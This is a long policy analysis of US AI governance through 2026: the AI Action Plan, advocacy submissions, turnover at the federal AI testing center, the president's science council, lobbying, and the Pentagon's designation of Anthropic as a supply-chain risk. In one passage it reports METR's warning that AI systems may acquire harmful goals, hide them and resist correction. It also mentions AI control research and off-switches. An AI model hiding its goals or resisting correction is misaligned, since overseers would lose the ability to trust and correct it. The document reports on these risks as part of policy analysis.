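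Two other passages covered security at AI labs and incident response, which means planning for when an AI system fails or is attacked. For incident response, NIST and the testing center were to work with industry on standards for response teams, and officials were to add AI to CISA's playbooks. For lab security, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the testing center and the intelligence agencies were to help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff. DHS was also to set up a center, the AI-ISAC, where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI security threats. Researchers at IAPS welcomed the attention to security, and one of them, Christopher Covino, warned that investment in AI would be wasted if a hostile actor stole or sabotaged the results.

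### What points the other way

The plan first recommends removing rules. The White House budget office was to work with every agency to revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hindered AI. Officials were to review Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden and seek changes to any past FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

The White House also put financial pressure on the states. Agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding it, and to limit it where state rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its own work. Officials said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, but they didn't define "prudent". In Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action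 Plan*, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union doubted that the FCC had any authority over AI and said the idea stretched the law "beyond all recognition".

The pressure on states mattered a great deal to safety advocates, even though the plan did not attack their ideas directly. Congress was inactive, so only the states were likely to pass binding laws on frontier models, as California did with SB 53 two months later.

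Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to find and manage AI's risks. IAPP found that many of the commenting organisations had supported the framework. The removal was a loss for people who worry about bias and disinformation. It had little effect on work on weapons or loss of control, and the framework was to remain.

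The most important omission is any duty on developers. The White House did not propose requiring them to test a model before release, report the results or meet a safety standard, and it did not revive the reports Biden had required. It also encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". The clearest condition it did set for frontier developers was that the government should buy language models only from companies that kept them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

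The same day, Trump signed three executive orders that made parts of the plan binding on agencies. They covered "woke AI" in government, data center permits, and exports of American AI, but not the passages that safety advocates had welcomed.

### Two submissions compared with the plan

The Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, worded its comment, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), to appeal to Trump's officials. Jason Van Beek, who wrote it, had advised the Republican senator John Thune for 20 years. In the first heading, he urged the government to "protect the presidency from power loss to an out-of-control AI". He based his case for banning superhumanly persuasive AI partly on Trump's order against "engineered social agendas".

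Anthropic (2025) told OSTP that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or 2027. Its requests were modest given this forecast. It mostly asked the government to learn more, guard American technology and use more AI itself.

In the table, "adopted" means that the White House recommended essentially the same measure, and "partly" that it recommended a weaker or narrower one.

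| Submission | Request | Result | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Moratorium on systems that could escape human control | Absent | Research on AI control |
| Future of Life Institute | Government insight into superintelligent systems, with emergency plans | Partly | Tests with developers, and incident response |
| Future of Life Institute | Mandatory off-switches | Absent | Nothing comparable |
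| Future of Life Institute | Tougher antitrust enforcement | Absent | A review of FTC cases that may burden AI |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superhuman persuasion | Absent | Nothing comparable |
| Future of Life Institute | A formal role for religious communities | Absent | Nothing comparable |
| Future of Life Institute | Tracking of job losses, state by state | Partly | A national research hub on AI and work |
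| Future of Life Institute | Export controls on the most dangerous models, open ones included | Absent | Support for open-weight models |
| Future of Life Institute | Chips that reveal their location and shut down without a renewed licence | Partly | A recommendation to "explore" location checks |
| Future of Life Institute | Security conditions for privileged access to the power grid | Absent | Nothing comparable |
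| Future of Life Institute | Whistleblower programme | Absent | Nothing comparable |
| Future of Life Institute | Duty to report critical security incidents within 72 hours | Partly | Encouragement to share information on vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic | Keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with companies | Adopted | The renamed center leads tests with developers |
| Anthropic | National security tests designed with defence and intelligence agencies | Adopted | The same |
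| Anthropic | A government team with AI and security expertise | Adopted | Recruitment of leading AI researchers |
| Anthropic | Classified computing for these tests | Partly | Classified computing for AI in general |
| Anthropic | Required testing, if evidence shows critical risks | Absent | Tests in partnership with developers |
| Anthropic | Stricter chip export controls, including on Nvidia's H20 | Partly | Better enforcement and controls on chipmaking parts, but nothing on the H20 |
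| Anthropic | Export controls on certain model weights | Absent | Support for open-weight models |
| Anthropic | Much better security at AI labs | Partly | Help against hackers and insiders, and standards for high-security government data centers |
| Anthropic | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Partly | Faster permits and use of federal land, but no target |
| Anthropic | Rapid adoption of AI across government | Adopted | The same |
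| Anthropic | New survey questions on AI's economic effects | Partly | Analysis of data that agencies already collect |

The White House adopted four of Anthropic's eleven requests in full, adopted five in part and left out two. It adopted none of the Future of Life Institute's twelve in full and only four in part. These totals are crude because they count a moratorium the same as a survey question, which matters far less. Still, officials were willing to have the government study AI and protect it from theft. Wherever either group asked them to compel developers to do something, they left the request out or made it voluntary.

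Officials also took up only part of a third submission, METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work without human help, warned that such systems would plausibly acquire harmful goals, hide them and resist correction. It asked the government to help developers improve their security and internal controls, and to lead work on standards for how and when developers should measure their models. Officials took up security and the science of measurement, but set no standard for when developers should test. Like Lutnick, they asked the center to look for hidden malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems.

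The table does not measure influence. Anthropic's *Thoughts* on the plan said that many of the recommendations "reflect" the company's submission, which may be true, but the administration itself and much of the industry also wanted permits for power plants and AI in government offices. Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute had Republican credentials and used the administration's vocabulary, yet he got none of the prohibitions he wanted, so the obstacle was probably the prohibitions themselves rather than how he presented them.

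### How people received it

Business was delighted with the plan, which Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) called the industry's "dream", although one Silicon Valley association found the order on "woke" AI ambiguous and too political. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction".

The White House press release *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from Anthropic and dozens of other companies and trade groups, including coal miners and soft drink makers. It quotes the start and end of Anthropic's statement but omits the middle, which contained the company's objections. In the full statement, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic asked for national rules that would make leading developers report publicly on their safety tests.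 It also criticised the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China, and opposed blocking state laws while Congress had not acted. Still, it described the plan's attention to misuse and future risks as "appropriate and excellent".

*Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collected statements from many organisations. Most of the safety advocates were pleasantly surprised. Among them, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the plan most exactly, saying it was about "increasing oversight of AI systems" while keeping a "hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations", and that its targeting of state safeguards was a cause for concern.

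Civil rights, privacy and consumer protection groups responded most angrily. EPIC, a privacy group, called the plan "yet another gift to Big Tech". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology liked the plan's support for evaluations and security, but objected to the changes to NIST's framework and said the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained that states could not tell which laws would count as burdensome or which funds they might lose. More than 90 organisations, including labour unions and environmental groups, had launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the plan's release, according to the AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*.

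The White House kept much of the work on catastrophic misuse and discarded much of the work on bias and misinformation, separating two meanings of "safety" that Biden had combined in one order. People who cared mainly about weapons and runaway systems could find a good deal to like in the plan, unlike those who cared mainly about discrimination.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute supported the plan but warned that a future administration could easily undo many of Trump's AI policies, and he wanted Congress to act. Trump had undone Biden's AI policy in the same way, and the safety provisions in Trump's plan were no better protected.

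### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

For *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. It found that agencies had finished a public piece of work for seven, partly implemented 54 and begun nine more. It could not verify the other 33. Agencies had done best on recommendations that only required issuing a document, and worst on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreement with others.

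The record is fairly good on safety work that needs little more than documents and skilled staff. The testing center published guidance on testing, advice on incidents, and evaluations, including a preliminary assessment with its British counterpart of how well a Chinese model, Kimi K3, could carry out cyber attacks. The NSF funded testbeds in farming, transport and other fields. NIST drafted an analysis of security gaps in AI data centers. The Wilson Center could not find evidence that agencies use the testing center's findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

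The administration moved more slowly on biosecurity. An executive order of May 2025 had already given OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the rules on screening DNA orders. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether OSTP had done so, and in August the Wilson Center found no replacement. The White House released one on 5 November 2026, more than fifteen months after the plan.

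The new policy is stronger than the 2024 rules, under which suppliers attested that they screened their orders. It requires everyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The policy's strength will depend on the standards and tests for suppliers, which NIST still has to write. The requirement doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Earlier in the year, researchers, biotechnology developers and AI companies had asked Congress to require screening by law.

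The policy also places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. It is sensible to stop an attack at this stage because a dangerous design can't do harm until someone makes it. This recommendation was the closest in the plan to a binding safety rule, and it may have got as far as it did because it didn't require the White House to regulate AI models.

It is unclear what happened to several other recommendations. The Wilson Center's account does not discuss DARPA's research programme on interpretability and control, the hackathon, the AI-ISAC or the changes to NIST's risk framework. It found no sign that OSTP had arranged for DNA suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, though some work may be secret. The uncertainty about DARPA's programme matters most to people worried about loss of control, because the programme was the plan's main attempt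 to address that risk.

The administration moved faster on deregulation. In September 2025, OSTP asked businesses which federal rules were holding AI back. In December, Trump signed an order that tied federal grants to a review of state AI laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. That month, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the plan's three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, and he did not include safety research or testing among them.

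Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, called the plan's emphasis on national security prescient but thought that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered" from it. In his June 2026 executive order, for example, Trump left out the testing center that the plan had put in charge of evaluating frontier models.

The White House had also told agencies, including the testing center by name, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. This required only money and a willingness to hire people whose experience was mostly at AI companies, not construction or agreements with foreign governments. The Commerce Department's reversal over Collin Burns casts doubt on that willingness.

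## Who was appointed, removed and consulted

The Commerce Department followed the AI Action Plan's advice to recruit leading AI researchers when it chose Collin Burns to run its AI testing center. His removal is the best-documented case of someone associated with AI safety losing a federal post under Trump. But access also depends on who held the other posts, who sat on advisory panels and whom officials met. Safety advocates' complaint that they were sidelined is largely right about posts but weaker about contact, at least for Anthropic, whose leaders and lobbyists were still talking to senior officials in 2026. There is far less public record of contact between officials and independent safety organisations.

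### Who made AI policy in 2025

Axios called David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda. Both came from Silicon Valley. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, is a technology investor who was the country's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, according to AFP's *Trump names tech titans to science advisory council* (2026).

They held similar views. Basu summarizes the agenda Sacks helped build as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, not catastrophic risk, as the main threat. Sacks and Krishnan both pushed for federal action to override state laws, and Kratsios described similar priorities to Congress. No one known mainly for work on severe AI risks is publicly known to have held a post of similar rank that year.

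Lynne Parker, a roboticist and specialist in AI policy, was probably the nearest thing to an independent expert. She was executive director of PCAST, the president's science council, until she left in August 2025. She had little to direct, because Trump did not appoint the council's first ordinary members until seven months later. In April 2026, FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026) noted that the White House had still not announced her successor.

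Paul Christiano, the clearest case of a safety advocate in federal office before 2025, worked at the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, well below the White House. Trump could have kept advocates at the same distance from power by leaving the top jobs to people like Sacks and putting a safety researcher in charge of testing. For a few days in April 2026, his administration appeared to be doing that.

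### Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of the technical staff from December 2024. The Commerce Department picked him to direct the testing center, then called CAISI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk about two months earlier, so someone at Commerce was willing to hire from a company in open conflict with the Pentagon.

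Ian Duncan of the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House pushed Burns out after four days on the job. According to MeriTalk's summary of the *Post*'s reporting, Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a blander account, which The Daily Signal published on 23 April. The department said it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and a spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership" without criticising Burns. The Daily Signal corrected its article, which had first said that Burns would leave the center.

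The correction bears on whether Burns ever became director. MeriTalk later counted him as one of two directors to resign within three months, but by the department's account he was a candidate it passed over. Both descriptions could fit someone who had started work that week but had not finished his paperwork.

The two accounts are also compatible on the main point, because a department can truthfully say that it selected another candidate even if the White House told it to. Employers do not usually look for a better candidate in a new director's first week, and the Commerce Department has not explained why its first choice stopped being suitable within days or when it began to consider Fall.

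The *Post*'s account gives a motive but leaves unclear whether the Commerce Department told the White House about Burns's work at Anthropic. The department can hardly have missed it, since Anthropic was his most recent employer and was on his public profile. Perhaps it never told the White House, which would be a failure of vetting. Or perhaps it did, and someone there objected only after seeing the name, which would be a decision about Anthropic.

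It is also unclear what officials disliked about the connection. They may have feared that Burns would favour his old employer. He could not easily have avoided this conflict of interest by recusing himself, since testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have been much of the job. They may have wanted nothing to do with a company that was fighting the Pentagon, in which case Burns suffered for a dispute in which he had no known part. Or they may have distrusted people who worry about catastrophic risk. Only this last motive would make this a case of excluding safety advocates for their opinions, and neither account provides direct evidence of it.

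Other contacts between the government and Anthropic in the same weeks suggest that the problem was the company or the particular job. The Daily Signal cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then available to only about 40 organisations. On 17 April, Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles planned to meet Dario Amodei about Mythos. The government was willing to use Anthropic's model and talk to the company's chief executive, but apparently not to let a former employee run the federal tests.

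### Chris Fall

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term, held senior management roles at the Office of Naval Research, and led work on national security and international affairs at the White House science office. He had then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research. He had more experience than Burns in running government science, but less in building frontier models.

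In June he held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute over Anthropic's newest models. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after about three months in the job. Collins (2026) wrote in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, "No reason has been provided."

A Commerce official then told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. This is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, which called him "the next Director" and, at least as The Daily Signal quoted it, mentioned no time limit. But the official also said that Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so he must have started looking almost immediately. That timing would fit either a planned departure or a decision in June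 to remove Fall.

Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, discussed the resignation alongside the center's work on Anthropic. The company had said that the center's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", and the Commerce Department had lifted its restrictions on the models after about two weeks. Nothing on the public record supports the inference, which a reader could draw, that Fall had annoyed someone by helping Anthropic. The account of the researchers' opinion came from the company they were testing.

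Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The center still had none in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year, although it named only Burns and Fall. The turnover is bad for the center whatever the cause. It is mixed evidence of a campaign against safety advocates, because Fall lasted only three months even though he had served Trump before and had no known tie to Anthropic or the safety movement.

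### The White House after Sacks

Sacks's position changed in March 2026, when Trump named him and Kratsios co-chairs of PCAST. At first it was unclear whether Sacks had given up any role. A senior Trump adviser said he would remain czar, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. By June, Axios was reporting that he had left the White House for the council and stepped back from daily work on AI. Krishnan planned to leave by the end of that month.

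Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy, still championed their approach in the White House. He had worked with both men to influence AI policy in Congress and to override state laws. Axios described him as the person continuing their work.

Sacks also kept direct access to Trump, which Burns lacked. In July 2026, when officials were again considering limits on Chinese AI models, Sacks argued publicly that the limits would mainly serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic, Straight Arrow reported. He lost little influence by leaving his government post, so job titles alone are a poor measure of access.

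The officials who gained the most influence, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, were not technologists. Bessent has no direct responsibility for testing AI, but Amazon contacted him in June with its worries about an Anthropic model. One of Axios' sources called him "the more reasonable actor" on Anthropic compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Another said that companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him as a "sober actor".

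Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Wiles, a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI day to day, listened to him and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Safety advocates had feared for years that a model might enable serious cyber attacks, and Bessent got that concern a hearing even though the advocates had not gotten anyone appointed.

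Bessent's role also caused friction with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who thought that the Treasury had become too involved in AI. Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. If Axios's account of the quarrel was right, neither side denied that the cyber risk was real. A White House spokeswoman said that Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was preparing to leave, which Axios said would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

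By September, Bessent was being considered for a revived AI czar post. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) described his role in AI policy as central and long-standing. He had also led AI talks with China that focused on safety and national security, according to *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump announced on 25 September that he wanted Bessent to stay at the Treasury.

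The job went instead to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Clayton, who also leads the new Super Intelligence Force, comes to AI from the intelligence agencies. His appointment is a real change from a venture capitalist who thought the fears were overblown. It suggests that Trump had come to see AI partly as a security problem, though it still did not put anyone from the safety movement in charge.

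Clayton's appointment also did not settle who coordinated policy. The Information reported that after Wiles's departure the White House was trying to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy. PYMNTS's *White House AI Approach Leaves Tech World Uncertain* (7 December 2026) reported that her exit left the technology industry worried about the administration's approach. Anthropic had particular reason to regret her departure, but companies that had never quarrelled with the administration also needed to know whom to contact there.

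### The president's science council

PCAST advises the president but cannot make rules. Trump has asked it for a report on AI risks, so its membership shows whose judgement he wants on AI safety. *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (White House, 2026) named 13 people in March besides the two co-chairs. The positions below come mostly from *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Friedberg is listed as an investor because that is his current public role.

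| Member | Position | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | General partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Investor |
| Sergey Brin | Former president of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Executive |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair and former head of Oracle | Executive |
| Michael Dell | Head of Dell Technologies | Executive |
| Jacob DeWitte | Head of Oklo, a nuclear power company | Executive |
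| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and head of a neurotechnology start-up | Executive |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle | Executive |
| David Friedberg | Former head of The Climate Corporation, an agricultural technology company, and co-host of *All-In* | Investor |
| Jensen Huang | Head of the chip company Nvidia | Executive |
| John Martinis | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara | Academic |
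| Bob Mumgaard | Head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Executive |
| Lisa Su | Head of the chip company AMD | Executive |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | Executive |

The council's 13 members are ten current or former executives, two investors and one university scientist. None is an AI safety researcher. Sacks, the co-chair, is not counted among the 13 and is also an investor. Seven of the 13 come from companies that sell AI models, chips or computing: Alphabet, AMD, Dell, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle, which has two. These seven know a great deal about what the technology can do, but they would also bear some of the cost if the council recommended strict rules.

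The absence of safety researchers is part of a wider change. In Trump's first term, eight of PCAST's 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives. Taylor found a similar balance under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. When Biden announced his council in 2021, the White House listed members' expertise in fields from astrophysics to cybersecurity but did not mention AI safety. Trump's second-term council therefore excludes nearly all of academic science, including safety researchers, who may not have had a seat on earlier councils either.

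The list also left out Sam Altman and Elon Musk, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, so Anthropic was not singled out. But the order that set up the council requires "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*. Trump had room to come closer to meeting that requirement, since *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* counted nine vacancies after the March appointments.

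### Lobbying and meetings

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew quickly during its disputes with the administration. The company spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026.

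The filings for the second quarter of 2026, the most useful for judging access, show that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, and members of both houses of Congress. The subjects included export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and defence procurement. Neither the Pentagon's designation nor the Commerce Department's June restrictions ended the company's contact with the executive branch.

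A company may spend more on lobbying because officials are listening, because they have stopped listening, or simply because it is growing. OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic, also set a record in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $1 million to Anthropic's $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both spent less than the largest technology companies. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, compared with nearly $2 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI.

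The imbalance in lobbying staff is just as large. Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them.

In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that monitors government. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." He was exaggerating, because some of the money came from Anthropic, which lobbies for certain rules. But he was right that the money comes from companies with products to sell. An independent safety group that wants stricter rules than Anthropic does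 cannot rely on Anthropic's lobbyists to argue for them.

Amodei had access to the administration that few campaigners have. Besides the planned meeting with Wiles in April, he had several calls with Bessent and Cairncross in June. He was at the White House on 29 September, when Trump and a group of AI executives spoke to the press after a meeting. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) includes a photograph of the occasion. By then, Anthropic was also preparing to brief 2028 presidential candidates from both parties, which would give it contacts that do not depend on Trump's staff.

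Some of these contacts were not consultation. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes the June calls as tense and part of a hurried effort to make Anthropic withdraw a model it had just released. Amodei had access, in that officials heard his case, but the calls were about a decision on his own product. Safety advocates want to be heard on the rules for everyone's products, preferably before officials have written them.

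None of these reported meetings involved an independent safety organisation. The best sign of access for such groups is the promise that the Super Intelligence Force will consult public interest groups, but the promise does not specify which groups will be invited or what effect they will have. Some safety organisations may well have spoken privately with officials, but neither the advocates nor the White House has published a list that would show whether they did.

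### What the records miss

Lobbying disclosures list the agencies that lobbyists contacted, but not the individual officials, the dates or what anyone said. They also omit much of the most valuable contact, because a chief executive who occasionally phones an official does not normally have to register as a lobbyist. Outsiders know about one call from Trump to Jensen Huang only because Huang took it on stage. Basu reported that Huang paused a live interview at the *All-In* summit in September 2026 to answer, and that Trump used the call to dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe.

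Visitor logs would help fill the gap. Biden published them monthly, but Trump's White House decided not to, as it had in his first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025). A spokeswoman, Taylor Rogers, defended the policy by saying that Trump was offering "a level of access and transparency never seen before", Fox News reported. Trump often talks to reporters, but that does not show who else talks to him, or how often his staff meet with Anthropic, Nvidia or a safety group.

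Outsiders are unlikely to force the release of the White House visitor logs. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, and two other organisations sued for the logs from Trump's first term. In May 2020 a federal appeals court held that the logs are not "agency records" under the Freedom of Information Act, the law through which the public can request government documents. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot request them until five years after a president leaves office, which is January 2034 for a term that ends in January 2029. Even then, the logs will show visits but not telephone calls.

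## The government's actions against Anthropic

The government took three actions against Anthropic in 2026 despite the company's access to senior officials. In February and March, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against its two newest models. Anthropic says the Pentagon punished it for its views on AI safety, while the government says it excluded a supplier it could not trust. One federal court has agreed with Anthropic and another with the government.

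### The contract and its two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, even though Anthropic had irritated the White House two months earlier by lobbying against a block on state AI laws.

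Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software can choose a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

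In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from early December until 4 March.

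Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people, and a manufacturer is well placed to judge its product's reliability. He objected to surveillance partly on technical grounds too, because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a view about what the law should be, and the Pentagon could reasonably ask why a supplier should act on it before Congress did.

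Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the law already limits the armed forces, and that a company which adds its own limits gains a veto over military operations. In a memo dated 9 January 2026, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The rule applied to all suppliers, which is evidence that he did not devise it to target one of them.

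### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

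Judge Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. The threats could both make sense if the military badly needed Anthropic's product but distrusted the company. However, the usual response to that problem is to find a second supplier, and Hegseth had said he had several.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. In earlier emails he had offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

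Trump responded on Truth Social the next afternoon, before the deadline. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" who had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. He directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

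About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Many AI safety advocates come from this movement, which uses calculation to decide how to do good. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

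Agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from its USAi service, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. On 2 March, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. He would later press for better relations with the company.

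### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Michael had written the supporting analysis, a four-page memo, the day before.

Michael's main fear was technical. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He thought the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, used the negotiations for public relations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during an active operation.

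In the Northern District of California, Anthropic's executives testified in writing that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. This is possible, but the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

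Michael's complaints about operations had some basis, though less than his memo suggested. He said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would understandably not want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone.

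The complaint about the active operation came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software contractor. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

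On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

Government lawyers later narrowed the ban considerably. They told the California court that a military contractor could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from engaging in any commercial activity with Anthropic. But he did not withdraw that order, so contractors had to decide how much to risk on the lawyers' reading of it.

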